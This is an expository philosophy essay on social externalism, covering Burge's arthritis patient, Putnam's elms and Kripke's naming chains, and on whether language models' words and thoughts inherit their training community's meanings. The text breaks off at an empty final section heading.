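# Social externalism and language models: does a system trained on a community's text share the community's concepts?

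## The arthritis case and how a language model learns words

Social externalism is the thesis that the content of a person's words and thoughts depends partly on how their community uses the words. The content of a word, sentence or thought is what it is about and what would make it true. A rival and perhaps more natural view is that content depends only on what is inside the individual, such as what she believes, remembers and can recognise. Externalists think two people could match in all of that and still have different thoughts, because their communities use a word differently.

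The American philosopher Tyler Burge gave the thesis its best-known argument in 1979, with a story about a man and his doctor. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, he is most famous for a wider doctrine called anti-individualism, which holds that the natures of most mental states that represent something depend on more than the individual's own body and characteristics. The social part of that doctrine bears on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they learn words from text a community has written. If a man can think about arthritis while mistaken about what it is, because of how the people around him use the word, then perhaps a system that has learned about arthritis only from text can also use the word with its ordinary meaning.

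### Burge's patient

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, complained that philosophers of mind had focused on the individual, whether they studied the inner mind, as Descartes did, or outward behaviour, as the behaviourists did. His argument against them has three steps.

He begins with a man who has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis. The man correctly thinks that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, that stiffening joints are a symptom, and that arthritis is better to have than liver cancer. He also mistakenly thinks that he has arthritis in his thigh. He is rational and speaks English competently. When he tells his doctor that the arthritis has spread to his thigh, the doctor says this is impossible because arthritis is specifically an inflammation of the joints, which is also how dictionaries define it. The patient is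 surprised, gives up the belief, and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

The patient takes the doctor to have corrected a mistake about arthritis, and does not protest that he meant something else by the word. Most listeners would also say that he had a false belief about arthritis, and so had a belief about arthritis. Philosophers call his condition incomplete understanding, which is using a word while being ignorant or mistaken about what it applies to. In a later reflection, quoted at the head of Silva Filho's *Entendimento incompleto e racionalidade*, Burge traces the thought experiments to noticing how many words he himself used without fully understanding them. He came to regard this as part of the human condition, at least in complex societies.

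In the second step, Burge keeps the man the same and changhis community. From birth until the moment he voices his fear, the man is physically the same in both versions and everything feels the same to him, with the same diseases, movements, sensory input and words running through his head. In both, he picked up "arthritis" from casual conversation or reading and heard nothing that bore on whether it could apply to his thigh. In the altered version, though, physicians, dictionary-makers and informed laypeople also apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh. Burge allows that nobody in that community may have singled out inflammation of the joints as a family of diseases, or that specialists may have another word for it that few laypeople use.

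In the third step, Burge judges that the man in the altered version lacks some, and probably all, of the beliefs that we would report with the word "arthritis". He does not believe that he has arthritis in his thigh, or that his father had arthritis. It is hard to see how he could have acquired the notion, since neither the word he learned nor any other word he knows means arthritis. We would need a new word to report his beliefs. Speaks (2018), in the student handout *Kripke's alternative picture of reference*, pairs "arthritis" with "tharthritis", which can serve here as a name for the wider group of ailments. When this man says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he expresses the true belief that he has tharthritis in his thigh.

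So the man's beliefs differ between the two versions, although everything about him, considered apart from his society, is the same. Burge concludes that his mental contents differ because his social environment differs. He adds that the man could have dropped dead on first voicing his fear, so the difference was already there before any doctor replied.

Burge's third step extends this point from the word "arthritis" to the man's beliefs. People identify beliefs by the clause after "that", as in "he believes that he has arthritis in his thigh". The man's thigh and his pain are the same in both versions, yet the belief he voices to the doctor is false in one and true in the other. If he had the same belief in both, nothing would explain this difference. The argument therefore rules out the view that the public word means different things in the two communities while the man's thoughts stay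 the same.

The result goes beyond a more familiar way in which surroundings affect belief. Burge's *Other Bodies* describes a man named Alfred who believes of a particular apple that it is wholesome. If someone swaps the apple for one that looks identical but is rotten inside, Alfred's belief changes from true to false, although nothing in Alfred has changed. Burge calls this fairly uncontroversial. The swap changes which apple Alfred's belief is about. In the arthritis case, the patient's leg stays the same, but the general notion under which he thinks about it changes. This is why so many philosophers found the case startling, and why some reject its third step, holding that the patient had an "arthritis" concept of his own all along.

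### Elms and beeches

Burge's patient has a false belief about what his word covers. A few years earlier, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Hilary Putnam had considered people who have hardly any belief on the matter, using himself as the example. He could not tell an elm from a beech, and he confessed that his concepts of the two were exactly the same, that of a common deciduous tree. Still, "elm" as he used it was true of elms, and "beech" was true of beeches. If he had pointed at an elm and called it a beech, he would have said something false. Since nothing in his head distinguished the two trees, something outside it must have determined which trees each word referred to.

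Putnam's explanation is that speakers share out the work, which he called the division of linguistic labour. Some people wear gold, some sell it, and some have the job of telling whether a ring is really gold. Everyone to whom gold matters has to acquire the word, but they need not all acquire a method of recognising the metal, because they can rely on a special group of speakers who have one. The community possesses the tests for gold, and through it even a ring wearer who can't recognise gold has a word that is true of gold and nothing else. Putnam compared such words to a steamship, which takes a crew to operate. He thought philosophers had modelled language too much on the hammer, which one person can use alone.

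He did not claim that every word works like this. "Chair" does not, since more or less everybody can recognise a chair. "Water" did not before the rise of chemistry, and now it does, because only a few speakers could tell water from a liquid that closely resembled it. His conjecture was that every linguistic community has at least some words whose tests only some of the speakers know. (Putnam's more famous Twin Earth story, about a planet whose seas hold a liquid just like water but with a different chemical formula, brings in the physical environment instead.)

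Names raise the same issue. In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke described how parents name a baby and other people pass the name on "from link to link as if by a chain". Someone who receives the name "Richard Feynman" this way still refers to Feynman, even if they could not tell him from another physicist. Philosophers call such a series of uses a causal-historical chain. Kripke added that each person who receives the name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker they learned it from.

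Putnam's elm and beech example supports a claim about words, but not Burge's further claim about thoughts. Putnam imagined an exact duplicate of himself in a community where people had switched the words "elm" and "beech", and said it would be absurd to think the duplicate's psychological state one bit different from his own. On his account, the two differ only in what their words are true of. Burge's arthritis case shows a difference in belief. A reviewer of Burge's collected essays, *Foundations of Mind*, objects that Putnam's slogan that meanings are not in the head suggests that only the outside world distinguishes a person from his duplicate, whereas on Burge's argument their thoughts differ as well.

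### How a language model learns words

A language model begins as a large network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, with more or less random starting values. Its developers gather an enormous body of text, most of it public, including web pages, books, encyclopaedias, news, scientific papers and discussion forums. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage of training, the network receives a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program then computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that did come next.

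In the text "Arthritis is an inflammation of the joints", the network predicts "joints" from the words before it. If it gave "joints" a probability of one half, the penalty is about 0.69, and if it gave "joints" one chance in a hundred, the penalty is about 4.6. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. Training a large model repeats this over trillions of tokens. To generate text, a program gives the trained network an opening, picks a next token according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the opening and repeats. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, describe such a model as a system that captures the statistical distribution of word sequences in a collection of texts and can generate new text from that distribution.

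Nobody teaches the network the word "arthritis" by pointing at a swollen knuckle, as a parent might teach a child. The network meets the word in medical textbooks and dictionaries, in patients' complaints, in advertisements for ointment and in posts by people who think they have arthritis in the thigh, and training on all of these texts adjusts the same parameters. Developers do filter their text, and many also train their models on images, but the training program does not label sentences as written by experts. If the network learns to treat a rheumatologist's sentence differently from a stranger's guess, it has to learn the difference from the surrounding text.

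This stage produces a base model, which has been trained only to continue text. Given the opening "I think I have arthritis in my thigh", it might continue with more of the same complaint, a sympathetic reply from another forum user, or the next line of a short story, depending on what sort of text usually follows. The continuation may include the doctor's correction, or just as easily a second person making the same mistake.

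Developers turn the base model into a chatbot by training it further. Typically they first train it on sample conversations in which a helpful assistant answers questions. People then compare two or more answers to the same question and mark the better one. The developers train a second network to predict those marks and adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. More recently, developers have added a great deal of training on tasks with a checkable result, such as a mathematical problem with a known answer or code that must pass tests. When the network succeeds, the training makes it more likely to repeat the steps it took. A chatbot that receives the sentence about the thigh will normally reply to the person who wrote it, and will probably mention that arthritis affects joints.

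In the further training, people judge what the network itself has produced, which doesn't happen to a base model. A rater who marks down an answer about arthritis in the thigh does roughly what Burge's doctor does, but the rater gives no explanation, and the network doesn't get the patient's chance to be surprised. Raters also reward answers that people like, which are not always the accurate ones. Some philosophers think this difference in training settles whether a system's words refer to anything. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that externalism implies that chatbots' words refer, but does not imply this for plain language models.

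### The inheritance argument

Put the patient and the language model side by side and an argument suggests itself:

1. A community's use of a word fixes the word's content even for a user who understands the word incompletely.
2. A language model that has learned the community's words from its text is such a user.
3. So a language model shares the contents that those words have in the community.

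Suppose, in a variation on Burge's case, that developers train a small model only on casual conversations in which people complain about their arthritis and never say what arthritis is. In another community, "arthritis" also covers ailments of the thigh, but people there happen to have written exactly the same conversations, and developers run the same training program with the same random starting values. The two trained networks have identical weights. Both print "He has arthritis in his thigh" about a man with a rheumatoid ailment there. If the inheritance argument is sound, the first network's sentence is false and the second's is true.

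The patient lacked a definition found in any dictionary, whereas a large language model has been trained on dictionaries and can usually give the definition on request. What a model trained only on text lacks is closer to what Putnam lacked when he could not tell elms from beeches, but the model lacks more, since Putnam could at least have gone to look at an elm. Mandelkern and Linzen contrast the links between words, which language models learn, with the links between words and the world, which are in doubt. A model's better grasp of definitions does not weaken the argument, because if a community's usage fixes content for people who understand a word badly, it presumably does so for those who understand it fairly well. Premise 2 depends mainly on what counts as a "user".

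Some philosophers reject premise 1. They hold that a community does not fix anyone's concepts, so the patient's word stands for whatever his own understanding makes it stand for. The same would go for a model. They could grant that a model is a user of English and still deny that it inherits concepts from the community. Any match between its concepts and ours would have to come from similarities in how we and the model apply and connect words.

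In *Reference Without Deference*, Cappelen and Deutsch accept premise 1 but reject a common explanation of it. Many readers of Burge and Putnam think the patient's word refers to arthritis because he practises semantic deference, letting his word mean whatever the experts mean by it. Cappelen and Deutsch answer that neither philosopher claimed this and that the word "deference" does not occur in either paper. In the arthritis case, Burge stipulates that the word has a different standard use in the second community, and nothing in the story depends on the patient's attitude to doctors. On Cappelen and Deutsch's own view, pure externalism, sharing a reference requires the right causal and historical links but no attitude of deference. This makes premise 2 easier to satisfy for language models, because one need only show that training on a community's text is the right kind of link. Mandelkern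 and Linzen are close to this position, although they treat whether the link is the right kind as a tricky question and don't claim a decisive argument that it is.

Most of the other disagreements concern premise 2. Those who follow Kripke's remark about intentions accept that community usage carries over to ignorant speakers who intend to use the word as others do, but they ask whether a language model can intend anything. Others think that only members of a community can rely on its usage, and that members must be open to correction and answerable for what they say. They can accept premise 1 for every member, including Burge's patient, and reject premise 2 because a model is not a member. For both groups, the difference between a base model and a chatbot may matter, since conversation and ratings at least look like the beginnings of membership. Mandelkern and Linzen report that a 2006 paper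 by David DeVault, Iris Oved and Matthew Stone found that externalism did not secure reference for the language software of that time, but allowed that it could in principle.

One can also reject premise 2 and keep much of the conclusion. A photocopy of a page about arthritis is about arthritis, though nobody counts the photocopier as a user of English. On this view, the text a model produces has meaning borrowed from the meaningful text it derives from, whether or not the model means anything by it. According to Mandelkern and Linzen's summary, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald hold a related view, that language models are not part of our speech communities but their words still refer because the models are causally sensitive to whether their data are intelligible.

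### Words and thoughts

The conclusion of the inheritance argument, that a model shares the community's contents, can mean two things. The first is that the model's words have the meanings they have in the community, so a sentence it prints using the word "arthritis" is about arthritis, and is true or false depending on the facts about arthritis. The second is that the model itself has thoughts with those contents, so it believes something about arthritis. The first can be true without the second, as with the photocopier, which prints meaningful sentences but has no thoughts.

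Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether the word "Peano" in a model's output refers to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. They set aside whether the model itself refers to him, a question that can have a different answer. They count any string of symbols a model outputs as a word, so the only dispute is whether the words mean anything. This question matters by itself because people say that chatbots make false statements about drugs or laws, and a string of symbols with no meaning cannot be false. Anyone who complains that a chatbot's statement is false is either assuming that the words have their ordinary meaning or complaining about how readers will take them.

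For the model's thoughts, Burge's argument gives less than it first seems to. Its opening sentence supposes a person who has "a large number of attitudes", an attitude being a mental state with a content, such as a belief, a desire or an intention. The patient worries about his thigh before Burge has argued for anything. In the altered community he has beliefs too, about tharthritis. Changing the neighbours changes what he believes and never touches the fact that he believes something. To carry the result over to a language model one would have to add two lines:

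4. A language model has attitudes that it expresses with the community's words.
5. So those attitudes have the contents that the words have in the community.

Nothing in the three steps supports line 4. Burge could take the corresponding claim about his subject for granted because his subject was a man visiting a doctor. If line 4 is true, his argument helps somewhat with line 5. It removes one reason for denying that a model's beliefs could be about arthritis, namely that the model has never had the disease or gets some of the facts wrong, since the patient's belief is about arthritis even though he gets a central fact wrong. But the patient also has many ordinary true beliefs about arthritis, and the case leaves open how many of these a thinker could lose before we should doubt that the thinker had the concept at all.

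## The view that a community does not fix a person's concepts

Only a minority of philosophers now reject the first premise of the inheritance argument, and so hold that the patient's community does not fix his concepts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers rejected Burge's anti-individualism when he first proposed it, but few did by the early twenty-first century. However, anti-individualism also covers the influence of the physical environment, so someone can accept it while doubting that other speakers' usage affects a person's concepts in the way Burge claimed.

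Critics can accept Burge's description of his two communities, but they dispute his judgment that the man's beliefs differ between them. Sawyer (2003), in *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism*, defends Burge but points out that he never offered his thought experiments as deductive proofs. One can consistently hold that the man has the same beliefs in both communities. She thinks the drawback is that one must then reinterpret a great deal of what people ordinarily say about each other's beliefs. Much of the dispute is about how serious that drawback is.

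### Other readings of the patient

Perhaps the patient's belief is about the word "arthritis". He thinks that the word, as people around him use it, applies to whatever is wrong with his thigh. That belief is false in his own community and true in the altered one, just as two people in different towns can both think "it is raining here" and only one of them be right. This reading explains the difference in truth that Burge relied on without requiring any difference in the man himself.

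Burge answers that the patient takes the correction to be about his disease. In a passage quoted in Segal's *A Slim Book about Narrow Content* (2000), Burge says the patient will be relieved, and that his relief depends on "a network of assumptions that he makes about his arthritis", including that it is a kind of disease. Segal thinks the relief would be foolish. "Arthritis" just means inflammation of the joints, which more than 200 different conditions can cause. The doctor knew from the definition, without examining the thigh, that it could not have arthritis, so the correction is unlikely to be good news about the patient's health. Whatever was inflaming his joints might now be causing the pain in his thigh. Segal is right about this, but foolish relief is still relief about an illness. If the patient's belief had been only about a word, he would have had no reason to be afraid.

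Segal's own view is that the patient has a different concept from the doctor, one that he applies to ailments outside the joints as well. His argument turns on the fact that "arthritis" and "inflammation of the joints" are synonyms:

1. The patient knows that his thigh is not a joint, so he does not believe that he has an inflammation of the joints there.
2. He does believe what he expresses by saying "I have arthritis in my thigh".
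3. So he has two concepts, one for each expression.
4. The doctor, who knows that the expressions are synonyms, has only one concept for both.
5. The patient understands "inflammation of the joints" perfectly well, so he and the doctor must differ over "arthritis".

Burge replies that two synonyms can express different concepts even for an expert. Segal illustrates this with an expert called Anna, who wonders whether an inflammation of the joints that lasts only a second or two should count as arthritis. Suppose she wrongly decides that it should not. To make sense of her doubt, we have to give her two concepts, although "arthritis" and "inflammation of the joints" mean the same. Segal answers that people sometimes introduce a new word by declaring it a synonym of an old one. The new word inherits everything from the old one, so it is hard to see how an expert could attach a different concept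 to it. Experts could coin such a word for arthritis, and the patient could learn it without connecting it to "arthritis". Segal could then run his argument with the new word. This seems a good answer, and it makes it hard to maintain that the patient and the doctor think of arthritis in exactly the same way.

Donald Davidson's work on interpretation also favours the individual speaker. In *First Person Authority*, he imagines two people with no common language who are left alone to learn to communicate. The listener can go only on the speaker's sounds and the circumstances in which he makes them, and the speaker's original community doesn't matter. Davidson says such a speaker's words generally mean what he intends them to mean, and it makes no sense to accuse him of misusing his language. Burge's patient, however, shares a language with his doctor. Davidson allows that a speaker can be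 wrong about what his own words mean, because their meaning depends partly on the clues he has given his hearer. Someone who says "arthritis" to an English-speaking doctor, with no further explanation, has given a strong clue that he means what doctors mean by it.

A third possibility is that the patient had no determinate belief about his thigh until the doctor corrected him. Someone might hold this view because of a worry Segal mentions, that it is hard to understand how a person can believe a thought he does not fully grasp. But the patient also believes that he has had arthritis in his ankles for years. If an incomplete grasp of arthritis stopped him from having beliefs about it, he would not have that true belief either, and Putnam would have no beliefs about elms. A more cautious view is that the patient's word definitely covered his ankles, but nothing had yet settled whether it covered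 his thigh. However, the patient accepts that he was wrong, and he could not have been wrong if the matter had been open. This isn't decisive, since people sometimes treat a decision about how to use a word as a discovery.

### Loar's two kinds of content

The American philosopher Brian Loar offered a way to accept much of what Burge says about belief reports without accepting his conclusion about minds. He distinguished the content that a "that"-clause reports, as in "he believes that he has arthritis", from the content that explains what a person does. In Loar's case, as Segal retells it, the two differ, though people usually assume that they are the same.

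Suppose the patient goes to France and learns the word "arthrite" without realising that it means "arthritis". He now accepts the English sentence "I have arthritis in my thigh" and rejects its French translation. He isn't irrational, so he must have two concepts, even though the words have the same public meaning.

Suppose he also reads in a French magazine that people with *arthrite* should give up tomatoes. He has long accepted the English sentence "I have arthritis in my ankles", so it is true to say that he believes he has arthritis in his ankles. Yet he keeps eating tomatoes, because it has never occurred to him that he has *arthrite*. If a French doctor then tells him that he has *arthrite* in his ankles, he will give up tomatoes. The report "he believes that he has arthritis in his ankles" was true before and after this conversation, so it can't explain why he changed his diet. He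 changed it because he formed a new belief, which happens to fit the same "that"-clause as the old one.

The reverse happens in Burge's story. We report the beliefs of the two versions of the patient differently, since one believes that he has arthritis in his thigh and the other that he has tharthritis there. But they worry in the same way, make the same appointment and point at the same leg, so it is natural to explain their behaviour by attributing the same belief to both. The content of such a shared belief is called narrow content, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* (2002) defines as mental content that does not depend on the individual's environment. Philosophers disagree about whether any mental content is narrow.

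The French example shows that the patient and the doctor don't have exactly the same concept, but not that the patient's concept applies to the ailment in his thigh. Kripke described a man who has heard of Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the statesman and does not realise that they are the same person. This man has two concepts, both of Paderewski. The patient could likewise have two concepts of arthritis, one more confused than the other, and his community could still determine what both are true of. Segal goes further and argues that the patient can't mean arthritis by "arthritis", because that is what he means by "arthrite". He also argues that we should treat both versions of the patient as having the same concept, because the word plays the same role in their thinking. By his own account, this second argument is much less secure than the one from "arthrite". It also assumes that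 a concept's role in a person's thinking settles what the concept is true of, which Burge denies.

Burge's other main reply is that we report the patient's belief with the ordinary word, and don't credit him with a private concept that he expresses with the same word. Segal responds that such a report can be true if the reporter's sentence is similar enough in content to one of the person's beliefs, and that the conversation sets how similar it must be. Small differences usually don't matter to anyone, so we use the ordinary word. Heck similarly sees no general reason to think that a belief report can be true only if its "that"-clause has exactly the same content as the belief.

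If that is right, then even if everyone agreed with Burge about what to say, this would establish only which reports are acceptable, not what concepts the patient has. Segal's account has its own difficulty, though, because he thinks the patient has the same concept in both communities. If "he thinks he has arthritis in his thigh" is close enough to count as true of the patient in our community, it should also be close enough in the altered one, where Burge judges it false. Segal must either reject that judgment or explain why we should apply a stricter standard there. Experiments could test whether people in general share Burge's judgment.

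Of these objections, Loar's distinction has held up best. It is compatible with Burge's claim that the community makes a difference to what the patient's beliefs are about and what would make them true, but it casts doubt on whether this difference matters for explaining what the patient does. McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, goes further and argues that both Burge's supporters and his opponents have claimed far more for his argument than it shows.

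### Could the definition be wrong?

The philosopher Åsa Maria Wikforss disagreed with Burge for a different reason. As Sawyer presents her view, the patient has the ordinary concept of arthritis, but he would have the same concept in the altered community. Experts can be wrong about the definitions they agree on, and future medical discoveries might convince doctors that arthritis can affect the ligaments too. So the two communities in Burge's story may have different theories about the same disease, and the patient may have made no mistake about the concept.

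Sawyer's first answer is that Wikforss confuses what people in Burge's thought experiment can know with what is true in it. The patient's neighbours may be unable to tell whether he has a false belief or they have a false theory. But Burge stipulates that "arthritis", as they use it, applies only to ailments of the joints, and he is entitled to do so because the thought experiment is his. Such cases surely occur. Someone who calls overstuffed armchairs "sofas" probably has an incomplete grasp of what a sofa is, and we don't have to suppose that she has discovered something about furniture.

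Wikforss's and Segal's arguments also undermine each other, so a critic of Burge can't rely on both at once. Segal's argument from synonyms works best if "arthritis" just means inflammation of the joints, in which case doctors could not discover it in the thigh. Wikforss's argument requires that doctors could make that discovery.

Sawyer's second answer is that Burge has another argument that doesn't depend on misunderstanding. In a 1986 paper, he described a man who knows that people define sofas as furniture for sitting on but comes to suspect that they are really works of art or religious artefacts. He proposes sensible tests of his theory, but the theory is wrong. In the altered version, the things that look like sofas really are works of art or religious artefacts, and most would collapse if anyone sat on them. Burge suggests calling these "safos". The man is physically the same in both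 versions, but he has false beliefs about sofas in the first and true beliefs about safos in the second.

This avoids Wikforss's objection but somewhat weakens the social part of social externalism. The two men's thoughts now differ because both the objects around them and the ways people talk are different. Sawyer quotes Burge's conclusion that social practices are often "not the final arbiter" of what people think. Segal adds that the sofa sceptic, unlike the arthritis patient, refuses correction from others, which makes it less plausible that their usage determines what his word covers.

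### Applying the objection to language models

If a community does not fix the patient's concepts, it presumably does not fix a language model's either. On Segal's view, the two small networks with identical weights, trained in different communities, must have the same concepts if they have any, because they are internally identical. So their communities' usage can't make one network's sentence about a thigh false and the other's true.

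Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy, who study language and the brain, take up this internalist position in *On the referential capacity of language models*, a reply to Mandelkern and Linzen. On the internalist view, meaning depends on what is inside the language user. Baggio and Murphy first object that Mandelkern and Linzen's examples are all names and words for natural kinds, such as "Peano" and "water". It is much less clear what thing in the world "democracy" or "love" could trace back to. "Here" and "now" need a speaker at a particular place and time, and a model's "us" needs someone to decide who is included.

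Baggio and Murphy's main objection is more general. They argue that people can communicate because each person has an internal language and these languages overlap enough. On their view, people use words to refer to things, and a word has no link to the world by itself. Mandelkern and Linzen contrast a friend's text message about Peano with a trail in the sand that ants have accidentally left in the shape of the same sentence, and claim that only the friend's words mean something on their own. Baggio and Murphy reply that both give the reader exactly the same kind of data. They say the difference is that the reader suspects the friend meant something by the message and interprets it accordingly.

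They don't think internalism supports attributing meaning to a model's words either. They hold that words give instructions to systems for thought, planning and reasoning, that models lack the systems that would give most words their meaning, and that models can't form intentions to communicate. If they are right, neither a model nor its words can refer to anything. They support this mostly by citing work on human language, and say comparatively little about what goes on inside a model. Someone who thinks recent models do plan and reason could accept their account of human meaning and still reject their conclusion about models.

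Baggio and Murphy see a practical problem with their conclusion: if "Peano" in a model's biography of Peano refers to nobody, it is hard to say that the biography contains mistakes. They suggest that a model's text can be about something even though neither the model nor its words refer to it. On this view, a model's summary of physics papers is about electrons because the same claims would be about electrons if a human had made them. But this makes the subject of the text depend on how people use the word "electron", so externalists may reasonably feel that Baggio and Murphy have reintroduced the community's usage under another name.

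### Meaning from the roles of words

Other internalists are more hopeful about models. According to conceptual role semantics, a word's meaning depends on the role the associated concept plays in a person's reasoning or in guiding her actions. Someone means arthritis by "arthritis" partly because she is ready to infer that a person who has it has a joint problem. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill applied this idea to language models in 2022. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, summarise Piantadosi and Hill as thinking that models learn how tokens relate to one another and can recover meaning from those relations, without separate access to the things the words are about.

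On this view, the patient and the doctor have different concepts, as Segal claims, because they draw different inferences with "arthritis". A large model trained on medical textbooks will usually infer, as the doctor does, that a pain in the thigh is not arthritis. If the model has concepts at all, its concept of arthritis could therefore be closer to the doctor's than the patient's is. This similarity wouldn't depend on the model belonging to the community or intending to follow it. A small model trained only on complaints about arthritis might have something like the patient's concept.

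The idea works most naturally for logical words, which don't stand for things in the world. Two rules capture the use of "and". From "A" and "B" separately, one may infer "A and B", and from "A and B" one may infer either part. On this account, a system that reliably follows these rules means "and" by "and". Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that the same pattern turns up in places where nobody would look for meaning. An AND-gate is a simple electronic component that gives a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high:

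| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | High |
| High | Low | Low |
| Low | High | Low |
| Low | Low | Low |

If we read "high" as true and "low" as false, this pattern is the truth table for "and". But the voltages don't have to stand for truth and falsity, and the same pattern could describe lights that are bright or dim. If we instead read "low" as true and "high" as false, the output is true whenever at least one input is true, so the same component computes "or". Following the pattern therefore does not by itself make a system mean "and". Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that the rules give "and" its meaning only if the sentences it joins already say something that can be true or false, and they think a model's sentences don't.

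The objection does show that "and" can't get its meaning from this pattern alone. But as an argument against models, it relies on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's separate case that a model's sentences say nothing, which they base on the claim that models lack the necessary intentions. Without that claim, a defender of conceptual roles can reply that a model's "and" joins sentences containing "arthritis", "joint" and "thigh", which have thousands of connections of their own, and that a reinterpretation that fits one small table might not fit all of those. Hattiangadi and Schoubye mention a bolder claim by Anders Søgaard, who argues that the arrangement of words inside a model has nearly the same structure as their arrangement in other languages, and even as the arrangement of things in perception and in physical space. They say this faces the same objection as Piantadosi and Hill's proposal. A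 close match with the structure of the world would at least rule out many more interpretations than the four rows of an AND-gate do, although one would still have to explain why a match in structure makes one thing represent another.

The AND-gate also raises a question about people, since a circuit of nerve cells could follow the same table. Conceptual role theorists can answer that a person's concepts also guide her actions. The patient's "arthritis" is connected to rubbing his wrists, and his "thigh" to the leg he shows the doctor. A base model trained only on text has no such connections. Models that take in images or operate software have some, so under this version of internalism they could have a better claim to meaning than a model trained on the same text alone.

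## The view that a word's history is enough

Baggio and Murphy hold that a word has no link to the world by itself. Philosophers who follow Kripke and Putnam can agree that a bare string of letters has none, but they think a particular use of a word does, because of where the user got the word. On this view, the word's past connects Putnam's "elm" to elms, and Putnam needs to know very little about that past. A language model also got its words from people, so if a word's past is enough for Putnam, it may be enough for the model.

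### Luke and the ants

Mandelkern and Linzen developed this idea to answer the objection that a language model receives only strings of symbols, and that the arrangement of symbols doesn't determine what they refer to. A model trained only on text has never tasted an apple and couldn't sort apples from oranges, so nothing seems to connect its word "apples" to the fruit.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument in 2020, which *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (Koch 2025) retells. In their story, an extremely intelligent octopus learns English by eavesdropping on people on land, until it can perfectly imitate how they use the word "coconut". They say it still wouldn't know what "coconut" means, because it has never been on land and can't connect the word to anything there. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that Bender and Koller were mainly asking whether a system could learn what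 words mean, which is a separate question from whether the words it produces mean anything.

Their own argument starts from the ants' trail and a text message from a friend, Luke, both of which read "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke is taking a logic class, and had never heard of Peano until he read an article consisting only of the sentence "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The article is wrong, because Kurt Gödel proved this. Luke's message is therefore false about Peano, but the ants' trail isn't false about anybody.

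Luke's knowledge can't explain the difference. His only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel, so if "Peano" in his message referred to whoever fits that belief, his message would be true. He has never met Peano and could not tell him from Gödel. Nor does his reference depend on a belief that Peano's contemporaries called him "Peano". If everyone who knew the two men had called both of them "Georg Kreisel", and later writers had given them the names we use, Luke would still refer to Peano. His remaining beliefs about Peano are trivial, such as that people around him call the man "Peano".

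Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that Luke's word refers to Peano because it descends from earlier uses that lead back to him, through the article and its author. Suppose a model trained on the same article prints "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic". It has had no experience of Peano, and perhaps it has no beliefs about him, but Luke's case shows that reference doesn't require much of either. The model's training text consists of "forms with particular histories of referential use", not the bare shapes that the objection assumed. The model has no access to those histories, but Luke refers to Peano even though he is wrong about the history of his own word.

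Their argument has four steps:

1. A word refers to something because a chain of earlier uses links it to that thing, and its user need not know about the chain.
2. The words in a model's training text stand at the end of such chains.
3. If a model's use of a word continues the chain in the right way, its word refers to what the earlier uses referred to.
4. A model's use of a word does continue the chain in the right way.

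Mandelkern and Linzen defend the first three steps. They think there is some reason to believe the fourth, but they don't claim to have established it.

A variation on the ants shows why the fourth step is difficult. Suppose someone at the picnic writes the sentence about Peano in sugar water, and ants gather along the letters. This line of ants does have a history that leads back to Peano, and it seems right to say that the sentence in the sand is false. The ants are no cleverer than before, so the history alone has made the difference. However, one could reply that the person with the sugar water wrote the sentence and the ants only made it visible. By contrast, nobody wrote the sentence that a language model prints. The network's parameters reflect the writing of millions of people, and it isn't obvious that training on this writing preserves a chain of uses.

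### Izzy and the speech community

Mandelkern and Linzen think the fourth step depends on whether models belong to our speech community. Systems such as ChatGPT appear to them to belong, because these systems seem to speak and interact in ordinary ways. They also think such systems look more like Luke than like the ants. But they allow that there might be compelling reasons to exclude models, and they answer only the most obvious ones.

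Perhaps members of a community must draw some of the same inferences from a word. A person who can't tell an elm from a beech still knows that an elm is a tree. A language model should meet this requirement, because it learns connections between words. Perhaps members must also intend to use words as the community does. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that such an intention could be very lightweight, as it must be in young children, and they leave open whether models can have it.

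They also agree that a model may belong to many communities, because its training text comes from so many people. If a model's training text came from both of Burge's communities, the model would belong to both, so the surrounding text, rather than its membership, would have to settle whether its word "arthritis" covers ailments of the thigh.

Treating fluency as evidence of membership in the community is odd, since Luke's case shows that a person can refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. A small child who repeats "Peano" after a parent isn't fluent but presumably belongs to the community. So fluency isn't necessary for membership, and whether it is good evidence depends on what membership consists in. Mandelkern and Linzen say they use the term in an idealised sense that philosophers have not fully spelled out.

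They end with a thought experiment about a man named Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that responds to his brainwaves, displays text and sends messages. He gradually learns to use it well and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". They think most people would say that Izzy has joined our speech community and refers to Peano, although he has never seen or touched anything outside the chamber. They think externalism explains how this is possible, and also how a model's words could refer.

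Izzy's case is a good reply to anyone who thinks that isolation from the world rules out reference. It is less help with other doubts about language models. Izzy is a human being who wants to leave the chamber, so nobody doubts that he has desires and intentions, but many people doubt that a language model has them. He also learned by exchanging messages with people who could answer him. A chatbot's later training is a little like this exchange, but a base model's training is not.

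### The dominant causal source

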